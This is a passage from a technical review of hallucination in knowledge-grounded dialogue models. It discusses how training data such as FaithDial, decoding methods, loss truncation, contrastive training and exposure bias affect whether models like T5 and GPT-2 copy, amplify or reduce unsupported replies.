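The shift from disclosure to edification matters because invented facts are more likely to mislead people than invented experiences. On Wizard of Wikipedia, CTRL hallucinated so much less than GPT-2 that it may still have invented fewer facts. On CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, it hallucinated about as often as people did, so the shift probably means that it invented facts more often than they did.

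### Why the dataset may matter

Rashkin and colleagues developed the codes for Wizard of Wikipedia, where the snippet is usually a single sentence, so high word overlap is a reasonable sign that a reply uses it. A TopicalChat snippet of about 300 words contains so many common words that an unrelated reply can match many of them by chance. The entailment classifier, which was trained on pairs of short passages, also performs poorly on long snippets. The codes were therefore probably less accurate in CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, and a model can't learn much from labels that are often wrong.

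Models also had fewer good examples to learn from in CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. The linguists judged 32.6% of human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia to be supported, counting uncooperative ones, but only 20.3% in CMU-DoG and 23.4% in TopicalChat. Copying a whole snippet is also less practical in these two datasets, since few people write 300-word replies in a casual conversation.

Daheim and colleagues also found that the codes reduced flagged hallucinations more on Wizard of Wikipedia than on DSTC9, a set of customer-service conversations that draw on lists of frequently asked questions. The share of replies that an automatic critic flagged as hallucinated fell from 24.3% to 10.3% on Wizard of Wikipedia, but only from 6.2% to 5.3% on DSTC9. Far fewer DSTC9 replies were flagged to begin with. Human agents in DSTC9 also end every reply with a follow-up question, which may make word overlap a worse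 guide to faithfulness. The experts' ratings did improve on DSTC9, from 89.7% of replies supported to 94.7%.

The underlying model may explain part of CTRL's weak results on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. For the BEGIN benchmark, Dziri and colleagues used a controlled T5 instead, and annotators found 30.8% of its replies not attributable across the three datasets combined. If each dataset supplied a third of the replies and every Wizard of Wikipedia reply was attributable, the rate on the other two would still average only 46.2%. That is well below the 66.5% and 63.9% that linguists found for human replies, so the controlled T5 probably hallucinated less than people on at least one of those two datasets. This comparison is only suggestive because different annotators labeled the two sets of replies. BEGIN also has no separate category for uncooperative replies, so some of T5's apparent success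 could come from copying.

### Controlling newer models

Developers now usually steer a model with instructions in ordinary language, a change that *Ontology-Driven Control of Conversational Agents with a Use-Case for Job Interview Practice* describes. Control codes are still used for narrower purposes. *Conversational Control with Ontologies for Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, discusses using them to set attributes such as the language level of a reply.

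Some recent methods teach models the difference between faithful and unfaithful text by deliberately creating unfaithful examples. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025) disables the parts of a model that help it use the source, which produces realistic errors. It then trains the model on faithful and unfaithful outputs, each marked with its own code. When the model generates text, the method exaggerates the difference between what it would write under the two codes. *RAC* (2026), which concerns search systems that ask users clarifying questions, creates unfaithful questions by mixing in predictions from a model that can't see the source. It then trains the search model to prefer the faithful versions.

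*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) trains models to copy from the source, and reports more accurate answers to questions. Copying makes sense when the source contains the answer, but in open conversation the source often doesn't, and copying produced most of CTRL's uncooperative replies. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) instead trains models to cite a passage within the reply so that users can check the claim.

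Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, found that newer chat models still face the choice between copying and hallucination. Their method, CoDe, makes two predictions for each next word, one with the snippet and one without. It combines the scores as

α × (score with snippet) + (1 − α) × (score without snippet).

The weight α rises when the model is more confident with the snippet or when the two predictions disagree strongly. A reranking step then favors words closely related to the snippet.

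Yang and colleagues tested CoDe on *FaithDial* conversations with Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable word, and context-aware decoding boosts words that the snippet makes more probable. The second column shows the share of replies that an automatic judge rated faithful. The score in the third column is higher when a reply uses the snippet without copying long passages.

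| Decoding method | Judged faithful (%) | Non-copying use of the snippet |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 79.7 | 34.3 |
| Greedy decoding | 86.9 | 30.0 |
| Context-aware decoding | 90.4 | 21.7 |
| CoDe | 90.8 | 29.9 |
| CoDe without reranking | 85.5 | 33.9 |

The first three methods show the familiar trade-off, with more faithful replies also copying more. CoDe was as faithful as context-aware decoding but copied no more than greedy decoding. Five human annotators compared replies to 200 messages and preferred CoDe to context-aware decoding for creativity by 5.5 to 1. Without reranking, CoDe was slightly less faithful than greedy decoding, so its gain in faithfulness came from reranking, which pulls the reply back toward the snippet.

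## Experiments that change the training data

If unsupported human replies cause models to hallucinate, a model trained on supported replies should hallucinate less. An audit can show that both people and models hallucinate, but it cannot test this prediction, because the models might have hallucinated anyway due to their earlier training or decoding method. Comparing the three datasets doesn't help much either. People hallucinated about equally often in all of them, so any effect of their hallucinations on the models would be hard to see.

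Researchers fine-tune the same model on two versions of the conversations, one with the original replies and one with corrected replies, and compare how much the resulting models hallucinate. The drop in hallucination with corrected replies shows how much the original replies contributed, and any hallucination that remains needs another explanation.

### How workers corrected the replies

For *FaithDial*, Dziri and colleagues had ten crowdworkers correct the wizard's replies in 5,649 Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. Workers replaced unsupported content in hallucinated replies with information from the snippet, added information to generic replies, and made uncooperative replies respond to the apprentice. If the snippet did not answer the apprentice's question, the wizard had to admit ignorance and offer a related fact. Workers had to paraphrase the snippet, and an automatic check stopped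 them from copying parts of it.

Workers edited 21,447 of the wizard's replies (84.7%). They had judged only 79.1% to be hallucinated, generic or uncooperative, so they evidently reworded some acceptable replies too. They also edited 28.1% of the apprentices' messages, some of which no longer made sense after the wizard's reply was corrected. In the surfing conversation, for example, the apprentice originally asked where the wizard liked to surf. After changing the wizard's reply to say that a bot cannot surf, the worker replaced this question with one about waves outside the ocean.

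Three new workers then checked 500 of the edited replies. By majority vote, they found hallucinations in 5.6%, compared with 71.4% of the original replies in the project's own audit.

### The effect on T5

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on FaithDial and, separately, on each of the three original datasets. All versions used nucleus sampling at p = 0.6. Three people rated each reply, with 200 replies per model and test set. The table shows the percentage of replies the raters considered hallucinated. The intervals were calculated in the same way as those for GPT-2 and DoHA.

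| Test messages | T5 trained on the original dataset | T5 trained on FaithDial | Difference (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 55.8 (Wizard of Wikipedia) | 23.2 | −32.6 | −41.6 to −23.6 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 48.0 | 24.2 | −23.8 | −32.9 to −14.7 |
| CMU-DoG | 68.4 | 48.4 | −20.0 | −29.5 to −10.5 |
| TopicalChat | 71.4 | 41.0 | −30.4 | −39.7 to −21.1 |

All four reductions are far larger than sampling error would produce, which is strong evidence that the training replies cause much of the hallucination. The results for CMU-DoG and TopicalChat are especially informative because a model usually does best on the kind of data it was trained on, yet T5 trained on FaithDial hallucinated less on these two datasets than T5 trained on the datasets themselves.

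In an exchange about *Mean Girls*, T5 trained on CMU-DoG replies that the film was really good and adds, "I bet it will win the Oscars." T5 trained on FaithDial names the writer, the director and the book the film is based on, all of which are in the snippet.

Training T5 on FaithDial helped only partly on these two datasets, where the model still hallucinated in 41.0% and 48.4% of its replies. Their snippets are much longer than those in its training data, and their conversations are less familiar. Raters also found its faithful replies less cooperative than those of the versions trained on the original data, by 0.46 points on TopicalChat and 0.14 on CMU-DoG, on a 1-to-4 scale.

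### What else the edits changed

Besides removing unsupported content, the workers gave the wizard the identity of a bot, paraphrased where the original wizards had often copied, and made more replies respond to the other speaker. In FaithDial, 35.5% of the faithful replies that contain facts also ask a follow-up question. Some of these changes could themselves have affected hallucination, although the bot identity is arguably part of the correction, because a bot can't truthfully claim to surf or to have parents in Kentucky.

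FaithDial is also only about a third the size of Wizard of Wikipedia, and the amount of training data can matter. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) tested this with models that write about financial data and sometimes invent numbers. Training on 3.5 times as much text of the same type lowered the hallucination rate by 17.9 points, though partly because the model got stuck repeating a sentence. At that larger volume, replacing some of the text with exercises in handling numbers raised the rate from 64.6% to 90.8%, so the type of data mattered more than the amount.

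Dataset size is unlikely to explain FaithDial's benefit. In a further test, Dziri and colleagues trained T5 on Wizard of Wikipedia and then on FaithDial, so that it saw more conversations than either of the other versions. It hallucinated in 20.9% of its replies, about the same as the 23.2% for T5 trained on FaithDial alone. The earlier training on thousands of hallucinated replies therefore had no measurable effect once T5 had trained on the corrected ones.

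The corrections may have caused a different problem. Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024), in *CHARP*, found that models trained on FaithDial learned to restate the snippet while largely ignoring the conversation. They tested GODEL, a version of T5 with extra training on dialogue, and scored its responses from 0 to 100 on how closely their wording matched the reference responses. GODEL scored 15.5 with the whole conversation, 14.3 with only the last message and 13.1 with no conversation.

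Ghaddar and colleagues then wrote 1,080 pairs of test examples in which the snippet contains one relevant fact and one distracting fact. In one, a person says that their sister works at a bakery in France, and later asks which other country would offer bakers great opportunities. According to the snippet, France has 34,000 bakeries and Germany has about 10,000. The reference response suggests Germany, but a model trained on FaithDial gives the figures for both countries, which the snippet fully supports but which don't answer the question.

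The *FaithDial* critic, which detects only hallucination, cannot catch this kind of failure. It flagged 16.0% of the reference responses in the new test but only 0.4% of the replies from a system that human raters had found to perform poorly. However, human raters found T5's faithful replies to ordinary FaithDial messages more cooperative when it was trained on FaithDial rather than Wizard of Wikipedia. The corrections therefore seem to help in typical conversations but not in those that require remembering what someone said earlier.

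### T5 compared with its training data

Dziri and colleagues used the ratings to show that FaithDial reduces hallucination. Comparing each model's ratings with those of the human replies it was trained on can also test for amplification. The human percentages below come from the two linguists for the original datasets and from the 500-reply check for FaithDial. Each version of T5 answered test messages from the dataset it was trained on.

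| Training data | Human replies hallucinated (%) | T5 replies hallucinated (%) | Amplification (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0 | 48.0 | −14.0 | −23.7 to −4.3 |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5 | 68.4 | +1.9 | −7.3 to 11.1 |
| TopicalChat | 63.9 | 71.4 | +7.5 | −1.6 to 16.6 |
| FaithDial | 5.6 | 23.2 | +17.6 | 11.4 to 23.8 |

On Wizard of Wikipedia, T5 hallucinated less than the people whose replies it learned from, so training on hallucinated conversations doesn't always amplify hallucination. T5 had no control codes or other special training to keep it faithful, and it used the same sampling threshold as the version of GPT-2 that hallucinated 19.2 points more than people did. The difference is probably due to the models themselves. The critic also flagged 60.1% of GPT-2's replies and 46.5% of T5's, the highest and lowest rates among four ordinary models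 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia.

Tests of Flan-T5 provide similar evidence. Even without control codes, the model hallucinated in at most 27.7% of its Wizard of Wikipedia replies, according to expert raters in Daheim and colleagues' study.

About 6% of the replies in FaithDial's training data were hallucinated, but T5 hallucinated in 23% of its replies after training on it, about four times as often. Most of the hallucination that remains after the data is cleaned must therefore come from something other than copying, such as T5's earlier training or the way it generates text.

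Differences in how people judged the replies weaken both comparisons. Two linguists labeled the human replies in the original datasets, while other raters judged T5's replies under different instructions. These raters first decided whether a reply made sense on its own, and judged whether it was supported only if it did. On the FaithDial test messages, 6.8% of the replies from T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia failed this first step. Counting all of them as hallucinations would raise the model's hallucination rate on these messages from 55.8% to 62.6%, about the same as the linguists' figure for human replies but still below the 71.4% from the project's own audit.

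FaithDial's 5.6% comes from a majority vote on edited replies, but Dziri and colleagues don't say how they combined the three ratings for each of T5's replies. If they counted a reply as hallucinated when even one rater objected, T5's rate would look too high in comparison.

The evidence that T5 reduces hallucination on Wizard of Wikipedia is moderate, while the evidence that it adds hallucination to clean data is strong. Only a much larger error would overturn the FaithDial result. T5 appears to hallucinate less than the humans in Wizard of Wikipedia, but that difference would disappear if T5's raters would have accepted about a quarter of the human replies that the linguists rejected. That much leniency is plausible, given how widely the audits of Wizard of Wikipedia disagree. For FaithDial to contain as much hallucination as T5's replies, the workers who checked it would have had to miss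 three-quarters of the hallucinations.

The experiment also gives a rough estimate of how strongly T5 responds to its training data. Correcting the replies lowered their hallucination rate by 65.8 points, from 71.4% to 5.6%. T5's own rate fell by 32.6 points on the FaithDial messages and 23.8 on the Wizard of Wikipedia messages, so between a third and a half as much. A straight line through the two results on the FaithDial messages is

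q ≈ 20.4 + 0.5p,

where p is the percentage of training replies that are hallucinated and q is the percentage of T5's. On this line, T5 would amplify hallucination if fewer than about 40% of its training replies were hallucinated and reduce it otherwise. Two points cannot show that the relationship is really a straight line, and GPT-2 would need a different one. Still, a relationship of this kind would explain how the same model could amplify hallucination from one dataset and reduce it from another.

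### Training only on faithful replies

Researchers can also clean a dataset by discarding the bad replies instead of rewriting them. Rashkin and colleagues trained T5 on only the roughly 12,000 Wizard of Wikipedia replies that had the most faithful value for all three control codes. The results below are for familiar topics.

| T5 training data | Training replies without predicted entailment (%) | T5 replies without predicted entailment (%) | Training replies in the first person (%) | T5 replies in the first person (%) |
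|---|---|---|---|---|
| All replies | 77 | 54.9 | 44 | 48.9 |
| Faithful replies only | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0.4 |

The classifier's results match the pattern in the human ratings. T5 had fewer unsupported replies than the full dataset but more than the filtered one. The same classifier scored the people's replies and the model's, so this experiment also avoids the problem of comparing different raters. However, the classifier tends to misclassify copied wording as support, and the filter selected replies that shared many words with their snippets. Some of T5's improvement may therefore be copying, and Rashkin and colleagues did not collect human ratings for this version.

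When trained on all the replies, T5 used first-person language slightly more often than people did, but when trained only on replies without it, T5 almost never used it. If this holds more widely, removing first-person language from the training data nearly eliminates it from a model's replies, though some unsupported facts remain.

Filtering also changes which conversational situations a model learns from. A wizard was more likely to write a faithful reply when the snippet suited the question, so the filtered data probably include few examples of how to reply when it doesn't. The FaithDial workers kept those situations and wrote better replies to them.

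### Loss truncation

Loss truncation selects examples to discard during training. Kang and Hashimoto (2020) developed it in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* for tasks such as writing news headlines. They start from the problem that a few strange examples can have a large effect on what a model learns under the ordinary training loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the human text. This loss is only 0.7 when p is 0.5, but it grows without limit as p approaches zero.

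The method first trains the model on everything, so that it learns to write fluently. It then keeps track of the losses on the last 10,000 examples and ignores any new example whose loss is in the highest fraction c. Kang and Hashimoto prove that

TV² ≤ ½ KL + 2c + c².

TV is the total variation distance between the model's text and human text. It is 0 if a perfect judge could only guess which is which, and 1 if the judge could always tell. KL measures how far the model is from the human data that remain after truncation. Suppose a model perfectly matches 90% of the human data but gives the other 10% a probability of zero. Its ordinary loss is infinite, even though TV is only 0.1. Discarding that 10% makes KL zero, and the formula then guarantees that TV is at most 0.46.

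This proof does not cover whether examples are supported by their source text, so loss truncation reduces hallucination only if unsupported examples have unusually high losses. Kang and Hashimoto checked 300 news headlines and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text they were based on. For example, one headline gave Thursday as the day Microsoft would release a software upgrade, but the text did not include the day. Headlines with unsupported facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others.

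*On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) reports less promising results for summarization. Many summaries still named people or things that were missing from the source, and clean and noisy training examples had almost the same loss, so the method could not distinguish them.

On Wizard of Wikipedia, loss truncation reduced T5's hallucination rate on the FaithDial test messages from 55.8% to 42.5%, a drop of 13.3 points (95% interval 3.6 to 23.0). It lowered the cooperativeness score only slightly, from 2.97 to 2.87. Control codes reduced hallucination by a similar amount but made replies much less cooperative.

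Loss truncation still had limited success. Most replies in Wizard of Wikipedia are hallucinated, so discarding a modest fraction leaves most of the hallucinations in place. Stock personal remarks may also be so predictable that their loss is low, so they aren't discarded. In one test conversation, someone asks whether the speaker has ever considered being a paramedic, and T5 with loss truncation replies, "I'm a nurse and I know a lot about EMS" (emergency medical services). On FaithDial, where there was little to discard, loss truncation made no clear difference.

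### Contrasting faithful and hallucinated replies

Dziri and colleagues also trained T5 to distinguish faithful replies from hallucinated ones, using an objective called InfoNCE. It represents the conversation and snippet together as a vector c, and each candidate reply as a vector x. The loss is

L = −log [exp(c · x⁺) / Σ exp(c · x′)],

where x⁺ is the faithful reply and the sum runs over that reply and up to eight hallucinated ones. The product c · x is larger when the two vectors point in similar directions. The objective therefore rewards the model for making the faithful reply a closer match to the context than the hallucinated replies are.

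With one faithful reply and eight hallucinated ones, the loss is log 9, or about 2.20, when all nine products are equal. It falls to 0.34 when the faithful reply's product is larger than each of the others by 3. This objective supplements ordinary training, which still teaches T5 to write the reply word by word.

Some of the hallucinated examples were the original wizards' replies. The team created others by changing a name or verb in the snippet and giving the altered snippet to a model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. InfoNCE needs a faithful reply for each context, so the team used it only with FaithDial.

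The table shows human ratings on the FaithDial test messages. Cooperativeness scores cover only faithful replies.

| Training data | Version of T5 | Hallucinated (%) | Cooperativeness (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Ordinary | 55.8 | 2.97 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Loss truncation | 42.5 | 2.87 |
| FaithDial | Ordinary | 23.2 | 3.63 |
| FaithDial | Loss truncation | 24.2 | 3.59 |
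| FaithDial | InfoNCE | 19.9 | 3.79 |

InfoNCE lowered hallucination by 3.3 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points if the two sets of replies are independent samples. Dziri and colleagues mark this improvement as statistically significant, but they also mark as significant a difference of only 0.9 points between InfoNCE and control codes. Samples of 200 could hardly establish a difference that small unless the models failed on almost exactly the same messages. Changing the training data had a much clearer effect than changing the objective.

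When asked about becoming a paramedic, T5 trained on FaithDial with InfoNCE replies that it is a bot and can't be one, then describes the job using the snippet. In a separate test of 200 questions that the snippets could not answer, raters judged 83.2% of its replies appropriate, compared with 33.3% for T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia with loss truncation. The two models differ in both training data and objective, but the data probably explain most of the difference in ratings, because FaithDial explicitly includes examples of admitting ignorance.

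### Recent experiments on false facts

The dialogue experiments above and the tests of loss truncation on headlines and summaries concern statements that the source text does not support. In the three experiments below, the models answer without a snippet, and the errors are false statements about the world or about invented facts. These experiments can show how errors in fine-tuning data spread, but their error rates are not comparable with those for dialogue.

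FaithDial compares only two levels of hallucination in the training data. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven, from 0% to 100% wrong answers. The questions were about fictional entities, so the model could not already know the answers. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell and the model gave more wrong answers with high confidence. Both changes happened faster when the wrong answers to a question agreed with one another. If dialogue models behave similarly, a common remark such as "I love it" might spread more easily than many different invented facts.

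Xu and colleagues also found errors after training on clean data. Their model, trained on 30,271 questions with entirely correct answers, still got 6.8% wrong. They suspected that similar questions interfered with each other. After they removed questions that closely resembled the confident errors, the error rate fell to 3.8%. But their filter would also have removed the questions that produced those errors, so part of the improvement may come from an easier test.

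*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tests ways to filter training data. It fine-tuned three chat models to write biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions, using either Wikipedia text or text each model had generated. One filter kept claims that Wikipedia supported. Another used a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The table gives the results for biographies written by Mistral 7B, one of the three models.

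| Fine-tuning text | Filter | Claims in new biographies supported by Wikipedia (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | None | 54.9 |
| Wikipedia | Probe | 66.9 |
| Generated by the model | Random | 53.4 |
| Generated by the model | Wikipedia | 69.5 |
| Generated by the model | Probe | 76.6 |

Removing unsupported claims helped much more than removing claims at random, which agrees with the FaithDial result. But the most accurate training data did not produce the most accurate model. Training on Wikipedia text worked less well than training on filtered text from the model itself, and filtering with the probe worked better than checking claims against Wikipedia, even though the probe let through more false claims. This is probably because Wikipedia contains many facts the model did not already know, and training on them encouraged it to make claims about unfamiliar people.

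In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) investigated why new facts have this effect. They fine-tuned a model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. Accuracy on those facts reached 93% early in training, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new ones. Accuracy stayed high when the training data contained only known facts.

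Kaplan and colleagues traced most of this damage to interference between similar names. They taught the model which countries invented places were in, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names but by no more than 4 with the codes. In their mathematical account, learning a new fact changes the model's answer about an old one in proportion to the overlap between its internal representations of the two names. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece can therefore push the answer for Milan toward Greece.

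To limit the loss of accuracy, Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model after a first round of training on known facts. They then penalized later versions for predictions that differed from the copy's. This reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

They also considered whether fine-tuning teaches a model to answer even when it doesn't know the answer. That would be closer to a dialogue model copying the wizards' habit of going beyond the snippet. It does not fit their results, because training on the realistic names and on the codes encouraged answering equally but caused very different amounts of forgetting. However, their experiment measured forgotten facts, so it doesn't rule out copied habits in dialogue. Wizards often added facts from memory, and training on these could make a model get related facts wrong, but this interference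 would not explain why T5 claims to be a nurse.

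## Why a model would copy, intensify or reduce an error type

A model that learned the human conversations perfectly and sampled each word from the learned probabilities would hallucinate as often as the people in those conversations did. Copying is therefore the baseline, and both amplification and reduction need a cause.

To see why, let x be a context (the conversation so far plus the snippet) and f(y | x) the probability that the model gives to reply y. The share of the model's replies in category c is

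q(c) = E[Σ f(y | x)],

where the sum covers every reply that would belong to c in that context and E averages over contexts. If f matches the probabilities of the human replies, the sum equals the human share in each context, so q(c) = p(c) and A(c) = 0. This holds for every category, however common or harmful it is.

Small learning errors have limited effects. Total variation distance, which appears in Kang and Hashimoto's formula, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of replies. A model at a distance of 0.05 from the human replies can't raise or lower any category by more than 5 percentage points. GPT-2's rise of 46.3 points in full hallucination on Wizard of Wikipedia puts its replies at a distance of at least 0.46, leaving aside sampling error and any difference between the training and test conversations. Its learned probabilities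 must have been badly wrong, distorted by the decoding rule, or both.

### How choosing the likeliest output amplifies a majority

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives an example in which decoding alone amplifies a bias. A dataset contains photos of female health workers that don't show who is a nurse and who is a doctor, and two-thirds of the labels are "nurse". A model that has learned the right probabilities but always picks the most likely label calls everyone a nurse, so the share of nurses rises from 67% to 100%. If the model instead draws labels at random according to those probabilities, the share stays at 67%.

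The model that amplifies the bias is also more accurate, so choosing between the two by accuracy would favor it. It is correct on two-thirds of the photos, while random draws in a 2:1 ratio are correct on only (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9 of them, or 56%.

Something similar happens with real photos. Taori and Hashimoto trained a model to label pictures of activities. For activities in which people had labeled 60–80% of the subjects female, the overall female share was about 70% in the human labels and 90% in the model's. For activities with mostly male labels, the model increased the male share.

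Taori and Hashimoto call a training procedure consistently calibrated if its models reproduce the rate of some property in their training data to within an error δ:

|E[φ(x, y)] − E[φ(x, f(x))]| ≤ δ.

Here y is the human output for input x, f(x) is the model's output, and φ scores the property of interest. The expectations average over inputs, training samples and trained models. The inequality must hold for every way people might have labeled the same inputs, so matching one dataset by chance isn't enough for a procedure to qualify.

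For dialogue, φ can be 1 when a reply belongs to category c and 0 otherwise. The left side is then the size of A(c) as a fraction. A measurement on one dataset can only give a lower bound on δ, which is about 0.46 for GPT-2 and full hallucination.

The error matters more when models' outputs become training data for later models. Suppose each round adds m human examples and k examples from the latest model, and the developer then retrains on everything. Taori and Hashimoto prove that, if δ doesn't grow as the dataset does, amplification never exceeds

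δ × (m + k) / m.

If half of the new examples come from the model, the limit is 2δ. In an image dataset that was half dogs, δ was small, and the share of dog labels rose by only 0.3 points over 90 rounds. In the activity photos, δ was so large that the limit exceeded 100%, and the female share reached 95% within 16 rounds. The limit would also exceed 100% for GPT-2's total hallucination on Wizard of Wikipedia, since 62.0 + 2 × 19.2 is 100.4%. Dziri and colleagues trained only on human replies, so this feedback didn't affect their results, but it could affect anyone who trains on model-written conversations.

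### GPT-2 with sampling and with beam search

Taori and Hashimoto also tested GPT-2, which they fine-tuned to complete sentences from the web, some of them toxic. They compared nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 with beam search, which here kept ten promising partial sentences at each step and looked for the most probable complete one. Training started with 20,000 human examples, and each round added 1,000 human and 4,000 machine completions.

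| | Human text | Nucleus sampling, at first | Nucleus sampling, after 13 rounds | Beam search, at first | Beam search, after 13 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic completions (%) | 23 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 11.5 |
| Quotation marks per completion | – | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

Beam search made the text far more repetitive, which is why the quotation marks accumulated, while text from nucleus sampling stayed fairly stable. Only a minority of the human text was toxic, and GPT-2 produced less toxic text from the start with either method. The same model can therefore intensify one undesirable property and reduce another.

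Taori and Hashimoto also made beam search behave more like sampling by training GPT-2 five times as long, until it had nearly memorized its examples. The final count of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8. But perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts new text, rose from 32 to 599, which is too large an increase for most uses.

At p = 0.6, the lower setting used in the amplification study, nucleus sampling lies somewhere between these two methods.

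### A rough test on the human profiles

If GPT-2 amplified hallucination by favoring likely outputs, the most common categories in the human data should have grown and the others shrunk. Squaring each share and rescaling the results to add up to 100 imitates this effect. For Wizard of Wikipedia, the squares of 19.7, 42.3, 24.1, 8.5 and 5.3 sum to 2,858.5, so partial hallucination rises from 42.3% to 1,789.3 / 2,858.5, or 62.6%. The table gives the results for all three datasets, in percent.

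| | Full | Partial | Entailment | Uncooperative | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wizard of Wikipedia** | | | | | |
| Human | 19.7 | 42.3 | 24.1 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| Human, squared and rescaled | 13.6 | 62.6 | 20.3 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-2 | 66.0 | 15.2 | 11.7 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| **CMU-DoG** | | | | | |
| Human | 61.4 | 5.1 | 16.2 | 4.1 | 13.2 |
| Human, squared and rescaled | 88.7 | 0.6 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
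| GPT-2 | 75.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| **TopicalChat** | | | | | |
| Human | 46.8 | 17.1 | 22.9 | 0.5 | 12.7 |
| Human, squared and rescaled | 69.1 | 9.2 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| GPT-2 | 70.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 9.5 |

On Wizard of Wikipedia, squaring predicts about 63% partial and 14% full hallucination. Any power above 1 increases the lead of partial over full, but GPT-2 did the opposite, so another power above 1 would not help. Squaring predicts 76.2% hallucination overall, not far from GPT-2's 81.2%, so someone who looked only at totals would wrongly think the explanation had worked.

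Squaring does better on TopicalChat, where it predicts full and partial hallucination almost exactly. But full hallucination was already the largest category in both TopicalChat and CMU-DoG, so the results on both could also come from a model that produced mostly full hallucinations for some other reason. Of the three datasets, only Wizard of Wikipedia is one where the explanations predict different results, and the results there count against squaring.

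The test is rough because decoding acts on words within a context rather than on category totals. Suppose that in some context people might give any of 42 partly hallucinated replies, each with a probability of 1%, or any of four stock personal remarks that are fully hallucinated, each with a probability of 5%. Partial hallucination is then more common than full hallucination, at 42% to 20%, much as it is in Wizard of Wikipedia. Squaring the probability of each reply gives partial hallucination a relative weight of 42 × 1² = 42 and full hallucination 4 × 5² = 100, which makes full hallucination more than twice as likely.

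If GPT-2's personal remarks were repetitive, favoring likely outputs could therefore have produced its error profile. One way to check would be to count repeated phrases in the annotations Dziri and colleagues released. But the printed example, GPT-2's output about having done photography for over 15 years, does not look like a stock remark.

### Keeping the personal talk and dropping the evidence

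Another explanation is that GPT-2 learned how the wizards talked about themselves but not how they used the snippet. Where a wizard would combine an opinion with a fact from the snippet, GPT-2 would then give only the opinion, turning partial hallucination into full hallucination. The percentage of replies that contain something from the snippet is the sum of the percentages for partial hallucination, entailment and uncooperative replies.

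| | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 74.9 | 25.4 | 40.5 |
| GPT-2 | 30.5 | 17.0 | 20.0 |
| DoHA | 48.7 | 23.5 | 39.0 |

GPT-2 used the snippet less often than people did on all three datasets, although the difference on CMU-DoG only just exceeds sampling error. On Wizard of Wikipedia, it produced each of the three kinds of reply that use the snippet 36% to 49% as often as people did. DoHA, which has a separate attention step for the document, used the snippet about as often as people on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. It still hallucinated more than people on TopicalChat because it more often added something unsupported to what it took from the snippet.

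This explanation is an inference from the category shares, and nobody has tested it on these models. It fits a remark by Dziri and colleagues that "hallucination patterns are easier to learn than entailment". A model can offer an opinion about cinematography from the last message alone, but to write a supported reply it has to find the part of the snippet that suits the message.

The best evidence against this explanation is that Rashkin and colleagues' GPT-2 shared more words with the snippet than people did. If that happened because Rashkin and colleagues marked the snippet in the input, the problem lies in how Dziri and colleagues presented the snippet rather than in GPT-2 itself. A direct test would be to give each model an unrelated snippet and count how many replies change.

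Dziri and colleagues suggest four possible causes of amplification: exposure bias, maximum likelihood training on noisy data, sampling, and patterns learned in pre-training. They left testing all four to later work.

### Exposure bias

During training, a model predicts each word of a human reply from the human words before it. When it generates a reply, it predicts each word from its own earlier words, which may include mistakes it was not trained to recover from. This mismatch is called exposure bias. According to *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), words that commit a model to an answer stay in its context and influence what it writes next. A reply that opens with "I've been" is likely to continue as a personal story, whatever the snippet contains.

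If this were the main cause, a model should hallucinate more than people do, and a bad start should lead to a fully hallucinated reply. GPT-2's shift toward full hallucination on Wizard of Wikipedia fits this prediction. Mistakes that began after a supported opening would produce more partial hallucinations, but GPT-2 produced fewer.

The closest experiment is in machine translation. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a system to translate German medical texts into English, then tested it on other material, such as legal texts, film subtitles and the Koran. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the original. For example, the system translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it", which sounds like medical advice.

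Wang and Sennrich then trained the model further with minimum risk training, which avoids exposure bias. The model generates several translations of its own and learns to favor those closer to the human one. Hallucination on unfamiliar material fell from 33% to 26%. On medical texts, the ordinary system had hallucinated in only 1% of translations, so there was little to improve.

They also measured the probability the system assigned to each word of the correct translation, and compared this with the probabilities for unrelated sentences from the medical texts. On unfamiliar material, the system assigned a higher probability to the correct translation only for the first few words. After that, the unrelated sentence was about as probable, so a system that had started wrongly would have had no tendency to return to the correct translation.

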